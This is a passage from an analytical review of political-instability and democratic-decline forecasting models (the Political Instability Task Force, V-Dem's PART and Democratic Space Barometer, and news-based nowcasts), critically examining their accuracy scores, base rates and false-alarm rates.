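| Partial democracy with factionalism | 37 | 29 | 157 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13 |
| Full democracy | 2.7* | 1.7* | 3.5* |
| Infant mortality | 6.6 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Conflict in four or more neighbours | 22 | 17 | 1.1* |
| State-led discrimination | 1.9 | 3.2 | 0.6* |

Factional partial democracies have a much higher risk of an onset in every column. If a full autocracy had a 0.2 percent chance of an onset, an otherwise similar factional partial democracy would have about a 7 percent chance.

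The political scientist James Vreeland objected that this finding may be partly circular. Polity's coders consider low-level violence, such as voter intimidation, when they classify a country as factional, so the model may be using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding separate measures of civil violence and protest to the model. The effect of factionalism hardly changed, though it should have shrunk if factionalism were only a stand-in for unrest. This is a good reply for civil war but a weaker one for the loss of democracy, because bitter factional competition and manipulated elections could be early stages of the breakdown that the model is supposed to forecast.

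The team had expected to need a different, more complicated model for each kind of instability. Income, inequality, inflation, ethnic diversity and oil exports added nothing once the model included the four predictors. Marshall attributes this partly to many indicators moving together, so that one can stand in for another. Neural networks did not help much either, which seems to contradict King and Zeng. They may have added little because the five regime categories already capture the jumps in risk that a neural network would otherwise have to find.

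### Democratic reversals and civil wars

The model identified adverse regime changes more accurately than civil wars. It correctly classified 88 to 89 percent of regime-change onsets and 86 to 88 percent of their controls, depending on which control set the team used. For civil wars, both figures were around 80 percent. On the same regime-change cases, the predictors from James Fearon and David Laitin's civil war model, such as income, population and terrain, missed ten onsets on average, while the task force's missed six.

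Two of the four predictors contributed little to this success. Discrimination had no clear effect on regime change, and conflict in neighbouring states mattered in only two of the three control sets. The other two predictors, regime type and infant mortality, make a model close to the simple models of democratic breakdown that use income, since poor countries have high infant mortality.

The odds ratio of 157 rests on only 49 onsets, and its confidence interval runs from 21 to 1,164. The comparison group, full autocracies, also inflates it, because a country that already scores below −4 on the Polity scale cannot fall the six points that usually define an adverse regime change. A full autocracy normally counts only if it has a revolution or the state collapses, as in Iran in 1979 or the Soviet Union in 1991. Part of the model's accuracy therefore comes from identifying which countries are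 democratic enough to fall that far.

Comparing democracies only with each other avoids this problem. Based on the published coefficients, a partial democracy with factionalism had about 45 times the odds of instability of a full democracy, and one without factionalism had about four times the odds. These differences are still very large and make factionalism the task force's most useful finding for forecasting the loss of democracy.

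However, the model is of little use for predicting the decline of established democracies. It classified all members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that included Hungary, as full democracies, and full democracies had low risk scores.

### What "over 80 percent accuracy" means

Goldstone and colleagues reported that the model distinguished unstable from stable countries with over 80 percent accuracy two years ahead. To get a yes-or-no answer from a risk score, they chose the cut-off at which the model made the same percentage of errors on onsets as on controls. It then classified 80.3 percent of the onsets and 81.8 percent of the controls correctly. Goldstone (2008), in *Using Quantitative and Qualitative Models to Forecast Instability*, a guide for policymakers, describes the task force's accuracy as the average of two such rates. A model that catches 65 percent of crises and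 clears 75 percent of stable countries has an accuracy of 70 percent on this definition. (The "roughly 80 percent" in Parus Analytics' account of the task force is an AUC, a different measure that happens to give a similar number.)

In the matched sample, where one case in four is an onset, these rates imply 94 correct alarms and 64 false ones, so about 60 percent of alarms are right. Among all country-years, fewer than one in 50 has an onset, so the same rates would produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

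The team tested the model by training it on data up to 1994 and ranking every eligible country by its risk for 1995, using conditions in 1993. They repeated this for each year up to 2004, adding a year of data each time. In each year's ranking, they counted the top fifth of countries as predicted to become unstable. Before making these predictions, they corrected the coefficients for the make-up of the sample, as King and Zeng had recommended.

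| Forecast, 1995–2004 | Instability began | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth of risk | 18 | 233 |
| Everyone else | 3 | 992 |

The model correctly predicted 18 of 21 onsets, or 86 percent, and correctly classified 81 percent of the stable cases. Only 7 percent of its alarms were right, about four times the base rate of 1.7 percent. An analyst using the model would have had a list of about 25 countries each year, about two of which would go on to have a crisis.

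In the test on all countries, 14 crisis onsets fell in the top tenth of risk scores, which contained about 125 country-years, so the real rate was about 11 percent. The guide for policymakers reports that roughly 90 percent of countries in the top tenth had a crisis within two years, but that figure comes from the matched samples, in which the researchers had set the share of crises at a quarter.

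Some of the false alarms were countries that had an onset later than the model forecast. The team estimated that almost half the countries entering the highest tenth of risk would have an onset within five years, and nearly 70 percent within ten. Goldstone adds that a vulnerable country also needs a trigger, such as a rigged election or an assassination, to fall into crisis. No yearly index can predict the date of an assassination. On this view, many false alarms are vulnerable countries where no trigger occurred.

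The test was also less independent than it looked. The team re-estimated the weights each year from earlier data only, but it had already chosen the four predictors, the five regime categories and the threshold of four neighbours using data that ran to 2003. That data included 17 of the 21 onsets in the test. The team identified the other four later, so they are a fairer test, and the model placed three of them in its top fifth.

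Twenty-one events are also too few to estimate the model's accuracy precisely. A model that catches only 70 percent of onsets in the long run would still catch at least 18 of 21 about one time in twelve. The results do not separate the two kinds of instability that matter here. Nine of the 21 onsets were adverse regime changes on their own, and one of those was in Iran in 2004, which few people would call the loss of a democracy.

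### Accuracy after 2004

In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) reassessed the model over different periods and found that its predictive power varied a great deal. It was highest in 1995–2004, the decade the original team had used for its test, and relatively poor in the more recent period.

Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings, which began in late 2010, do not fully explain the decline in the model's accuracy. The uprisings broke out in autocracies, and the model treats full autocracy as one of the safest types of regime, so it was bound to rank these countries' risk too low. If the uprisings had been the only cause of the decline, the model might still have been sound for the rest of the world.

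They also found similar problems in two other models, one that predicts nonviolent uprisings and one that predicts the onset and continuation of armed conflict. Erica Chenoweth co-wrote both the reassessment and the first of these models. A single wave of revolutions in one region is unlikely to explain problems in all three models. The researchers conclude that the causes of instability change over time, and they warn that a successful forecast doesn't prove that the theory behind a model is right.

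Overfitting is another possible explanation, and it probably accounts for part of the decline. Researchers who try many variables and keep the best ones will end up with some that worked by chance, and these will predict less well on new data. But overfitting does not explain why the model did best in 1995–2004. Roughly 100 of the 117 onsets used to build it came from earlier years, so overfitting should have raised its accuracy in those years at least as much. The decade after the Cold War may have suited a model built around unstable, half-democratic regimes.

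*Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (Baillie, Howe and colleagues, 2021) reports that the measure of state-led discrimination has not been updated since 2009, so nobody can run the 2010 model on its original inputs for later years. This matters less for forecasting regime change, where the measure added nothing, than for forecasting civil war.

### Later models

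Baillie and colleagues tried to replace the 2010 model with one that anyone could keep running. They used the task force's list of events from 1976 to 2017, which gave 109 onsets in 5,421 country-years, a base rate of 2.0 percent. Of these onsets, 42 percent involved adverse regime changes. Since the data already existed, they used every country-year instead of sampling controls.

They began with the best predictor and added others one at a time until the forecasts stopped improving. They ended up with three predictors: the same five regime categories, infant mortality and the number of years since the last instability. For forecasts one year ahead, the regime categories alone gave an AUC-PR of 0.055. Adding infant mortality raised it to 0.093, and adding years since the last instability raised it to 0.108. A fourth predictor, population growth, raised it to 0.120, but the results varied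 so much between test runs that this gain could easily have been chance.

That score was for test years between 1975 and 1999. For the held-out years, 2000 to 2015, it fell to 0.078. The score of the model that looked two years ahead fell from 0.115 to 0.084. Guessing would score about 0.02 for the one-year forecasts, so the model was still useful, but most of its alarms would be false.

Baillie and colleagues find the result reassuring because the later scores lie within the range they had expected from the earlier ones. For the one-year model, however, that range ran from 0.04 to 0.18, so wide that even a serious loss of accuracy could fall within it. Some of the fall in scores may have come from instability being rarer in the later period, which by itself tends to lower AUC-PR. The decline in instability also seems to be why the models tended to predict more onsets than took place among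 the countries with the highest risk scores.

They found no clear benefit from training on more than about 17 years of history, which fits the view that older patterns lose their value. They also tried lasso regression, which automatically selects from a long list of candidate predictors. It kept 11 predictors on average, and a different set on every run. On the later years, the lasso model scored 0.038 for one-year forecasts, half the score of the three-predictor model, and it only matched the simpler model at two years. With about 100 events to learn from, a model that selects from a long list of variables has many chances to fit noise.

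The Task Force's model now lacks recent data for its most important predictor, which comes from Polity, because Polity's annual worldwide series stops in 2018.

A more recent model uses different predictors and forecasts different events. *A Probabilistic Measure of State Fragility* (Margalef, 2026) estimates the probability that each of 160 countries will experience state failure in the following year, covering 2005 to 2021. The model is a random forest, retrained each year on past data only. Its predictors cover politics, the economy, population, conflict in neighbouring countries and the country's recent failures. Political conditions, such as civil liberties and the exclusion of social groups from power, mattered most. Economic growth and inflation mattered little, as in the task force's work.

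When Margalef counts only countries that were not already failing, the AUC-ROC is 0.84 and the AUC-PR is 0.17. Over all country-years, the scores are 0.96 and 0.84, far above anything the task force's successors have achieved, but they include countries already in failure, about three-quarters of which are still failing a year later.

Even the lower figures are not comparable with the task force's, because they cover different events. A state fails on this measure if it has serious armed conflict, loses control of more than a quarter of its territory, or has both weak institutions and declining public services. Loss of democracy is not a criterion, so an elected government that took over the courts and the press would not count as a failure if it kept the peace and maintained public services.

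## How accurate are the forecasts built on V-Dem data?

In 2019 V-Dem began to publish forecasts of democratic decline separately from civil war, which the Political Instability Task Force had pooled with it. Many researchers already forecast coups and armed conflict, but Richard Morgan, Andreas Beger and Adam Glynn, who wrote *Varieties of Forecasts*, knew of no public system that warned of moves towards autocracy. They built one, Predicting Adverse Regime Transitions (PART), to help governments and aid agencies decide which countries to watch.

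An adverse regime transition is any drop on the Regimes of the World scale from one year to the next, so one model has to predict very different events. *Democracy Facing Global Challenges* (Lührmann, Gastaldi and colleagues, 2019) gives three examples: the 2014 military coup in Thailand, the Bangladeshi government's violent suppression of protests in 2012, and the gradual weakening of Hungary's courts and press under Viktor Orbán.

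### How the regime-transition model works

The training data have more than 7,000 rows, each describing one country in one year with over 400 variables. They start in 1970 and cover between 135 and 169 countries a year. The variables include V-Dem's own measures of democracy, United Nations figures on GDP and population, data on which ethnic groups hold power, a list of coups and records of armed conflict. V-Dem added 35 indicators of digital politics to its dataset in 2019, but whether they improved the forecasts is a separate question. The team lags every variable by a year, so it pairs a country's data for 2016 with what happened there in 2017 and 2018.

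Three algorithms learn from these rows. The simplest is a penalised logistic regression. It gives each variable a weight, adds up the weighted values and turns the total into a probability. With over 400 variables and only about 300 transitions to learn from, an ordinary regression would fit a lot of noise, so this version adds a penalty for large weights. It chooses the weights βⱼ that minimise:

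prediction error + λ × [α × Σ|βⱼ| + ½(1 − α) × Σβⱼ²]

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the mix of its two terms. The sum of absolute weights pushes the weights of unhelpful variables to exactly zero, and the sum of squares spreads weight across variables that move together.

A random forest grows many decision trees, each on a random sample of the rows, and considers only a few randomly chosen variables at each split. One tree might separate countries by the independence of their courts and then by income, while another might start with press freedom. The forecast is the average across all the trees. Gradient boosting also combines many trees, but it grows them one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones.

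The published risk is the plain average of the three models' forecasts. If the models give a country probabilities of 10, 20 and 45 percent and a transition follows, their squared errors are 0.81, 0.64 and 0.30, which average 0.584. The combined forecast of 25 percent has a squared error of 0.563. Averaging forecasts never produces a squared error larger than the models' average squared error, and it reduces the error more when the models disagree more.

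The best single model may still beat the average, but a forecaster can't reliably identify it in advance. In *Data for Democracy*, a student project modelled on PART, Warode, Winkler and Wirth (2022) trained gradient-boosted trees and a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates events from non-events. The two models scored almost the same in validation, but the support vector machine did significantly better in the test on 2016 to 2020.

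V-Dem's team repeated the whole procedure for each new forecast, retraining the three models with another year of data.

### The back-test scores

V-Dem reports that the averaged model had an AUC-PR of 0.45 and an AUC-ROC of 0.85 in test forecasts for 2010 to 2019. A forecast that gave every country the base rate would have an AUC-PR of 0.04 and an AUC-ROC of 0.50.

Comparing the AUC-PR with the 4 percent base rate overstates the model's improvement on guessing, at elevenfold, because that rate is a long-run average and transitions were more common in at least some of the test years. In 2017 and 2018, 14 countries, or 8.3 percent, had a transition, so guessing would have scored 0.083. Lührmann and colleagues report an AUC-PR of 0.372 for those two years, about four and a half times as high. That is still a substantial gain, but it is roughly the same multiple of guessing that Baillie and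 colleagues achieved with three predictors for political instability, a rarer event. Such multiples are only a rough guide when the events differ, but they give no sign that 400 variables are far better than three.

PART's AUC-ROC of 0.85 is also modestly higher than the scores of simpler methods. Treisman's back-test of democratic breakdown, which used only two predictors, scored between 0.76 and 0.82. However, PART's score for 2017 and 2018 alone was 0.81.

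Some of PART's score comes from the way V-Dem defines the event. Closed autocracies are already in the lowest category and cannot move down, so a forecaster can correctly rank them as least likely to do so without any other information. If 25 of the 155 countries without a transition were closed autocracies, ranking them last would by itself raise the AUC-ROC from 0.50 to 0.58. Treisman's model did not have this advantage because it covered only democracies. A fairer baseline for PART would use each country's current category and its distance from the cutoff for the next category down.

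Lührmann and colleagues also report an AUC-PR of 0.46 from cross-validation, in which they split the data into seven parts and predict each part from the other six. This is a weaker test than the back-test because, if the parts mix years, the model can learn from 2018 data when it predicts 2012. The two scores are close, which is mildly reassuring, since a model that relied on later data should do noticeably worse when it can use only earlier data.

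### Hits, misses and false alarms

The 2019 report contains two lists of the ten countries most at risk. The team produced the list for 2017 and 2018 after those years had passed, using only earlier data. The list for 2019 and 2020 was a live forecast.

| Rank | 2017–2018 (back-test) | 2019–2020 (live forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kenya | Philippines |
| 2 | Guinea-Bissau | Fiji |
| 3 | Moldova | Mali |
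| 4 | Albania | Hungary |
| 5 | Philippines | Guatemala |
| 6 | Togo | Kosovo |
| 7 | Mali | Kyrgyzstan |
| 8 | Lesotho | Moldova |
| 9 | Ivory Coast | Bosnia and Herzegovina |
| 10 | Kosovo | Tanzania |

Five of the ten countries on the back-test's top-ten list had a transition, as did nine of the 159 countries outside it (5.7 percent). Precision was therefore 50 percent and recall 36 percent. Ten countries picked at random would have included, on average, fewer than one that had a transition.

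The result was also better than the model's own probabilities implied. In the team's simulations, the most likely number of transitions among the ten countries was three, and the chance of five or more was 14 percent. This corresponds to an average risk of about 30 percent per country, if the risks are similar and independent. The model may have underestimated the risk in its highest-risk countries, or the result may have been luck, and one list isn't enough to tell which.

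Two of the hits differed greatly in seriousness. Togo's government banned protests and imprisoned opposition leaders and supporters, and Amnesty International reported that some of the detainees were tortured. Albania's score on one component of liberal democracy slipped from 0.80 to 0.79, just below the cut-off for a liberal democracy. Each counts as one adverse regime transition. Lührmann and colleagues acknowledged the problem but argued that most of the five hits were serious events or part of a longer erosion. They also warned that Albania might move back and forth across the cut-off in the coming years, though they hoped it would settle as a liberal democracy.

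In the simulations, the live list had a 75 percent chance of including at least two transitions. This implies an average risk of about 25 percent per warning, so readers should have expected seven or eight of the ten to be false alarms.

V-Dem's current data date Hungary's democratic breakdown to 2018, before the forecast window opened. On those data, Hungary is a false alarm on the live list, unless it took a further step down, and a miss on the back-test list, which left it out. Hungary had at first looked like a correct forecast, because the 2019 report did not count it among the nine democracies that had broken down in the previous ten years, and a year later *State of the world 2019* (Maerz, Lührmann and colleagues, 2020) called it the European Union's "first ever authoritarian member state".

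The forecast for Mali was more clearly correct. Soldiers overthrew its president in August 2020, and a military government that holds no elections fits the definition of a closed autocracy. India was probably the most important miss. The 2019 report described it as an electoral democracy in decline, but it was not among the ten countries most at risk. In the data V-Dem released in 2021, India was an electoral autocracy by the end of 2020.

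For the other eight countries, whether the forecast counts as correct depends on which release of the data a researcher uses, and V-Dem's dashboard does not settle the question. It marks past risk scores in blue where a transition followed and in purple where none did, but the scores come from rerunning the models on version 12 of the data. Its figures for 2019 and 2020 are therefore a back-test and may differ from the forecasts V-Dem published in 2019.

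### The Democratic Space Barometer

V-Dem's other project, the Democratic Space Barometer, does not rely on boundaries between regime types. Beger, Morgan and Laura Maxwell built it on a framework from the International Republican Institute, an American organisation that promotes democracy abroad. The framework came out of workshops in 2016 with donors and aid organisations, and it defines six "spaces" where foreign assistance might help. V-Dem measures each space with an existing index.

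| Space | V-Dem index | What the index covers |
|---|---|---|
| Associational | Core Civil Society | Whether civic groups can form and work freely |
| Economic | Public Corruption | Bribery and theft by public officials |
| Electoral | Vertical Accountability | Whether citizens can hold the government to account through elections and parties |
| Governing | Horizontal Accountability | Whether courts and the legislature can check the executive |
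| Individual | Equality Before the Law and Individual Liberty | Access to justice, property rights, freedom of movement and religion, and physical safety |
| Informational | Freedom of Expression and Alternative Sources of Information | Censorship, harassment of journalists, and academic and cultural freedom |

V-Dem uses the data to set a separate threshold for how much each space's index must change in a year to count as an opening or closing event. Separate thresholds make sense because an ordinary yearly change in one index may be unusually large in another.

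Twelve random forests produce the forecasts, one for openings and one for closings in each space. V-Dem then derives the probability that neither event happens. The three probabilities usually add up to more than 100 percent, because a country can have an opening and a closing within the same two years. For example, if a country has a 30 percent chance of a closing and an independent 20 percent chance of an opening, the chance of neither is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 percent. The total is 106 percent, and the extra 6 points are the chance of both.

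When both probabilities are high, V-Dem suggests that the situation is fluid and that outside help might make a difference, though it advises users to look for more evidence about the country. Another possible explanation is that the index is simply unstable for that country, because the experts disagree or their scores change a lot from year to year.

The dashboard also ranks countries and divides them into five equal groups, from "highest" to "lowest", so about 34 countries are always in the "highest" group, however rare the event is. A user who looks only at the label could easily overestimate the danger.

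Yearly thresholds can also miss a government that weakens institutions a little at a time, because it may never cross the threshold in any single year. Hungary's long decline on the Liberal Democracy Index, for example, averaged only 0.03 a year. Such losses are added together in an episode but not in a closing event, so the Barometer is better suited to abrupt attacks on one part of a democracy than to slow erosion.

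CEPPS, a consortium of American democracy-support organisations, produced *The Closing Space Barometer* with funding from the US Agency for International Development. The Barometer presents the forecasts as part of a toolkit for people who run democracy programmes, and recommends them for strategic planning, programme design and preparing for risks. These uses can tolerate many false alarms, since an organisation that prepares for a closing that never comes loses fairly little.

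The dashboard gives no accuracy scores for the Barometer. Beger reviewed the project on 27 April 2026 in *Forecasting Shifts in Democratic Governance*, a working-group session at the University of Notre Dame's Kellogg Institute, but the institute's notice of the session includes no results. Anyone can now check the forecasts, because the code is public and the last two-year forecast window closed at the end of 2023.

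V-Dem's dashboards for both projects stop at the forecasts for 2022 and 2023. The 2025 cancellation of American democracy programmes, which ended DevLab's funding, does not explain this, because the next update would have been due in 2023. Newer work has moved towards shorter intervals. Djuve's *Forecasting Regime Breakdown* presents monthly forecasts of the breakdown of any political regime, including dictatorships, so they do not replace forecasts of either V-Dem target.

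### Which conditions predict decline, and which predict breakdown?

PART counts a liberal democracy losing its liberal status and an electoral democracy becoming an autocracy as the same event. *How democracies prevail*, by Vanessa Boese and co-authors, gives reasons to separate them. It covers democracies from 1900 to 2019 and uses the episode definition of autocratization.

Democracies rarely begin to decline. Boese and co-authors count 96 onsets in 4,374 country-years in which a decline could have begun, or about 2.2 percent a year, though 59 of the 96 came after 1992. Once a decline had begun, democracy often broke down. It survived only 19 of the 84 episodes that had ended by 2019. The 96 episodes included 516 country-years of democracy, so a democracy in decline has had roughly a 13 percent chance of breaking down in any given year.

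Boese and co-authors used a separate statistical model to find the conditions behind each stage. For the start of a decline, they used a regression with a correction for rare events. The second stage is harder to study because democracies that have begun to decline are not a random sample, and they may share weaknesses that also make breakdown more likely. The researchers therefore estimated two equations together, one for the chance that a democracy is in an episode of decline and one for the chance that it survives the year if it is.

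| Condition | Avoiding the start of a decline | Avoiding breakdown after a decline has begun |
|---|---|---|
| Strong judicial constraints on the executive | More likely | More likely |
| Longer and stronger past experience of democracy | More likely | More likely |
| Higher income per person | More likely | No clear link |
| More democratic neighbours | No clear link | More likely |
| Strong legislative constraints on the executive | No clear link | No clear link |
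| A military coup | Less likely | Less likely |

Countries with large populations or earlier episodes of decline also had a higher risk of a new episode. Countries were more likely to avoid decline in years when many other countries were democratizing.

Judicial constraints only weakly predict whether a democracy will begin to decline, because most democracies avoid decline even when their courts are only moderately independent. These constraints matter much more once a decline is under way. Past experience of democracy is a clearer predictor of whether a decline begins. In 2019, Tunisia and Nepal, which both had short democratic histories, faced a considerable risk of decline, while long-established democracies were highly resilient.

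The table is a limited guide to forecasting because the study measures how well conditions fit past events and does not test forecasts on new ones. The researchers lagged every predictor by a year except coups, which they measured in the same year as the outcome. Coups therefore help explain breakdowns, but a forecaster would have to predict the coup first. A government that plans to weaken democracy may also start by capturing the courts, so a fall in judicial independence may be the beginning of the decline rather than a condition that came before it. The one-year lag reduces this problem but does not remove it.

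The second-stage results also depend on the assumption that a country's earlier episodes and the number of changes happening elsewhere affect whether it starts to decline, but not whether it breaks down afterwards. The researchers make this assumption to separate the two equations, but it is debatable, since a country with several past declines may well have weaker defences against the next. The second-stage sample is small too, at 352 country-years. The findings on courts and past democratic experience are the most reliable, because they held up when the researchers changed the model and the thresholds for an episode.

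The study suggests judicial constraints, democratic history, income, regional democracy, population and past declines as the core standard covariates. Models should let their effects differ between stages. Decision trees can learn such differences on their own, for example by using income only for countries that have not begun to decline. But PART has only about 300 transitions to learn from, spread over three steps down the scale, so the trees may not have enough cases to learn these differences well.

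### Why the models do not show what drives a forecast

PART's dashboard lets users plot V-Dem's indices for a country next to its risk score. V-Dem warns that these plots are only descriptive, because the models are so complex that it is hard to identify which variables drive a forecast. If press freedom falls as the risk score rises, a user cannot conclude that the fall raised the score.

It is hard to tell which variables matter to these forecasts, partly because many V-Dem variables overlap. If the data contain two almost identical measures of court independence, the trees will sometimes use one and sometimes the other, and each will get about half the credit. If a researcher removes one, the trees use the other and accuracy barely changes. Both measures would then look unimportant, even though removing them together might make the forecasts less accurate. The overlap arises partly because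 the same experts answer related questions about the same country.

The three algorithms can also reach similar forecasts while using the variables differently, and averaging the results combines those differences. In the tree models, a variable's effect depends on the other variables. Low income might add a lot to the risk of a new democracy and almost nothing to the risk of an old one, so no single number describes income's effect. A variable's effect may also change with each yearly retraining.

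Warode and colleagues ranked the variables in their gradient-boosted model. The top three were an index of whether officials are elected, the independence of the body that runs elections, and the number of consecutive lower-house elections. Because these three were not correlated, the students concluded that they captured distinct aspects of elections. The number of consecutive elections might also be a proxy for the age of a democracy, which both Treisman and Boese and co-authors link to democratic survival. The ranking cannot distinguish between these explanations. The students had no equivalent ranking for the support vector machine, which did better on the test years.

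Even a reliable ranking would not identify causes. The CPS4D Working Group (2026), a University of Notre Dame team that applies machine learning to V-Dem data, distinguishes variables that influence democracy from those that matter most for accurate forecasts. Some variables with fairly small causal effects were very important for prediction, particularly where the relationship was nonlinear or had a threshold. Distance from a category cut-off is probably one such variable in PART. Albania's score of 0.80 helps to predict a transition because it is at the cut-off, but it does little to explain why Albanian institutions might weaken.

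V-Dem's scores of 0.45 and 0.85 are for models that use the full set of more than 400 variables. To find out what any group of variables contributes, a researcher would have to remove the whole group, retrain the models and repeat the back-test.

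## Does news coverage give earlier warning than yearly indices?

V-Dem published its scores for 2025 in 2026. If a government had packed its highest court in February 2025, no V-Dem score would have reflected this for about a year, and neither would any forecast built on those scores. Yearly scores also don't show the dates of events such as a coup or a vote to let a president stand for a third term.

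Newspapers report such events almost immediately, so teams in Barcelona and at the University of Pennsylvania have used software that reads news articles to make monthly forecasts. Whether this software improves forecasts is a separate question from whether a country's own technology, such as its surveillance systems or AI capacity, helps predict its democratic decline. Better software could improve the forecast even for a country whose government uses no surveillance technology.

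### Turning headlines into dated events

Vassallo, Philipp and colleagues (2026) look for military coups, evasions of term limits and the weakening of the judiciary in more than 170 countries. Their working paper from the Barcelona School of Economics is titled *Semantic Similarity Measures in Newspaper Text*. Two members of the team, Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, had already helped build a similar monthly system for armed conflict, which they and their colleagues describe in *Introducing a Global Dataset on Conflict Forecasts and News Topics*.

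The simplest way to find these events is to search for keywords. Keywords are less useful for attacks on courts or term limits, because journalists describe these in many different ways. The Barcelona team compares meanings instead. A language model converts each headline into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for headlines with similar meanings. The team picks example headlines for each kind of event and measures how close every other headline is to them:

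similarity = Σ hᵢ × eᵢ

Here hᵢ is the i-th number in the list for the new headline, and eᵢ is the i-th number in the list for the example. If both lists have a length of one, the result is 1 when they are identical and near 0 when the headlines are unrelated. In a teaching example from *Forecasting and Nowcasting with Text as Data*, by team member Vassallo (2026), the headline "Soldiers detain president after unrest" is classified as a probable coup, even though it shares no words with the example "Military seizes power".

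The system does this for about 6 million headlines and combines the results into monthly figures for each country, such as the average similarity to coup headlines. A classifier trained on known events then uses these figures to estimate whether an event took place, which the team calls a nowcast. People check the suggested events and add the genuine ones to the existing lists. A separate model uses the longer lists to forecast the risk of a new event over the next 12 months.

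This forecasting model is a random forest that combines news with the country's record of past events, World Bank economic data and V-Dem's yearly indices. News therefore supplements the indices rather than replacing them.

### Detecting events and forecasting them

The team trained the nowcast on data from January 1989 to December 2014 and tested it on later months, up to October 2025. *Tracking Democratic Erosion in Real Time*, the Barcelona School of Economics' summary of the research, reports that the method detected events better than keyword searches did. The evidence is a set of ROC curves, which plot the share of real events caught against the share of non-events wrongly flagged. Like the AUC-ROC, these curves can look good even when most alarms are false.

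Human checking removes the false alarms but cannot recover events the system missed. Vassallo says that detection works for coups, and that the Cline Center has added several events the system found to its widely used list of coups. Results for term limits are also good, but Vassallo expects human coding to remain important.

Forecasting is harder, because the model has to identify countries where the event has not yet happened. Vassallo gives scores for forecasts made between January 2010 and March 2025. The team retrained the model over that period, so each forecast used only earlier data. "Hard" cases are probably countries with no recent event, as in Mueller and Rauh's work on armed conflict.

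| Event within 12 months | AUC-ROC, all cases | AUC-ROC, hard cases | AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Term-limit evasion | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| Weakening of the judiciary | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Any of the three | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.29 |

The last row comes from a separate run, in which coups alone had an AUC-ROC of 0.72 instead of 0.76.

The model ranks countries much better than guessing, but its AUC-PR of 0.11 means that, averaged over the ranked list, only about one coup warning in nine is right. The warnings may still be useful, since the team finds that GDP per person is roughly 10 to 14 percent lower within a decade of a coup than it would otherwise have been.

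The AUC-PR of 0.29 for all three events together is much higher than the scores for single events, partly because the combined event has a higher base rate.

Each event also counts many times. A coup in June 2020 is a positive case for all 12 monthly forecasts made from June 2019 to May 2020. Fifteen years of monthly forecasts therefore contain far fewer independent tests than rows of data.

Training on several kinds of event at once improved the forecasts slightly. Adding coups to the training data raised the AUC-ROC for term-limit evasions from 0.78 to 0.80, and adding term-limit evasions raised it for attacks on the judiciary from 0.78 to 0.79. Vassallo suggests this may offer a measure of general institutional fragility. Both gains are smaller than the 0.04 difference between the two runs for coups, so they could be due to chance.

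None of these scores is higher than the AUC-ROC of 0.85 that V-Dem reported for its yearly model. The figures are not directly comparable, partly because closed autocracies raise V-Dem's, but there is no sign that monthly news makes the forecasts more accurate. The clearer advantage is speed. The system can detect an attack on a court within weeks, and a forecast made in March covers the next 12 months, while a yearly forecast may come out after part of its period has passed.

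Some evidence suggests that news coverage gives warning of coups. Headlines become more similar to coup headlines in the weeks before a coup, as well as after it. Part of the rise beforehand could come from reports of earlier plots or failed attempts.

### Machine Learning for Peace

The DevLab forecasts of civic space came from a project called Machine Learning for Peace. Moratz, Springman and colleagues (2025) write in *Tracking Civic Space in Developing Countries* that yearly expert scores are not designed to capture the everyday struggle over citizens' freedoms. Their dataset covers 65 developing countries from 2012 to 2024 and 20 kinds of event, including protests, arrests, censorship and changes to the law. It draws on more than 120 million articles, over 95 percent of them from news outlets in those countries. Software translates each article and identifies the main event and where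 it happened. The score for each kind of event is its share of all articles published that month, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Civic Space Data Dashboard*.

Monthly data can show patterns that don't appear in yearly scores. *Elections as Windows of Opportunity*, by Villamizar-Chaparro and Wibbels, covers 77 elections in 36 countries. In the six months before an election, backsliding countries had 57 percent more news about censorship than democracies did. This finding describes backsliding rather than forecasting it, because the researchers counted a country as backsliding only after V-Dem had moved it down a category.

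A measure based on news also depends on journalists being free to report. If a government silences the press, reports of repression may fall while repression rises. Many domestic outlets together give far more detail about each country, but they are also the ones a government can most easily close or intimidate.

*Machine Learning for Peace* (Soltani, Springman and Wibbels, 2024) reports a check of 40 events that the system detected in five countries between April and June 2024. The system identified the right type for 38 events and the right country for 34. The check did not measure how many events the system missed.

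The project combined the news data with economic data and, every three months, forecast civic space for the next six months. According to a January 2023 account by the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation, the forecasts explained over 70 percent of the monthly variation in a summary measure of civic space. At that time, the project tracked 42 kinds of event but published forecasts for only 15, and it found some events too unpredictable to forecast accurately. It had given advance warning of major protests in Serbia, mass arrests in El Salvador and the political use of defamation cases in Tunisia. Without the number of false alarms, these successes are weak evidence of accuracy.

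The 70 percent figure is also hard to judge without a baseline. A forecast that uses only a measure's latest value explains a share of the variation equal to the squared correlation between that value and the later one. If the correlation is 0.85, this forecast explains 72 percent. Civic space scores may well be that stable, since some countries have more protests or arrests than others year after year.

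The most detailed accuracy scores are for two other outcomes, the start of armed conflict and new high-level travel warnings from the US State Department. Soltani, Springman and Wibbels (2025), in *New Approaches to Forecasting Civil Violence and Geopolitical Crises*, first tested their conflict model on the second half of 2023. It had a perfect AUC-ROC and AUC-PR, but the test included only one new conflict, in Mali. When they tested it on a series of periods over about a decade, with more than 60 new conflicts, the AUC-ROC fell to 0.68 for forecasts three months ahead and 0.61 for six months. The AUC-PR fell to 0.03 and 0.02, compared with about 0.01 for guessing.

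The travel-warning model did much better, with an AUC-ROC of 0.87 and an AUC-PR of 0.26 three months ahead. Part of the improvement arises because a country that already has a warning cannot receive a new one until the old one ends, and the model's inputs identify these countries. They account for about 29 percent of the months without a new warning, so ranking them last would by itself raise the AUC-ROC from 0.50 to about 0.65.

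The model's probabilities are poor and appear to be far too high, although Soltani and colleagues call their Brier scores relatively low and take them as a sign of reliable probabilities. New warnings occur in 1.42 percent of country-months, so a forecaster who always gave that figure would have a Brier score of 0.014, where lower is better. The model's score is 0.14, ten times as high.

The team also used data up to December 2023 to forecast new warnings for March and June 2024. The model ranked Zimbabwe and Liberia highest for March, and Bangladesh and Zimbabwe for June. Of these three countries, only Bangladesh received a new warning. The team presented these results in November 2024, when the outcomes were already known.

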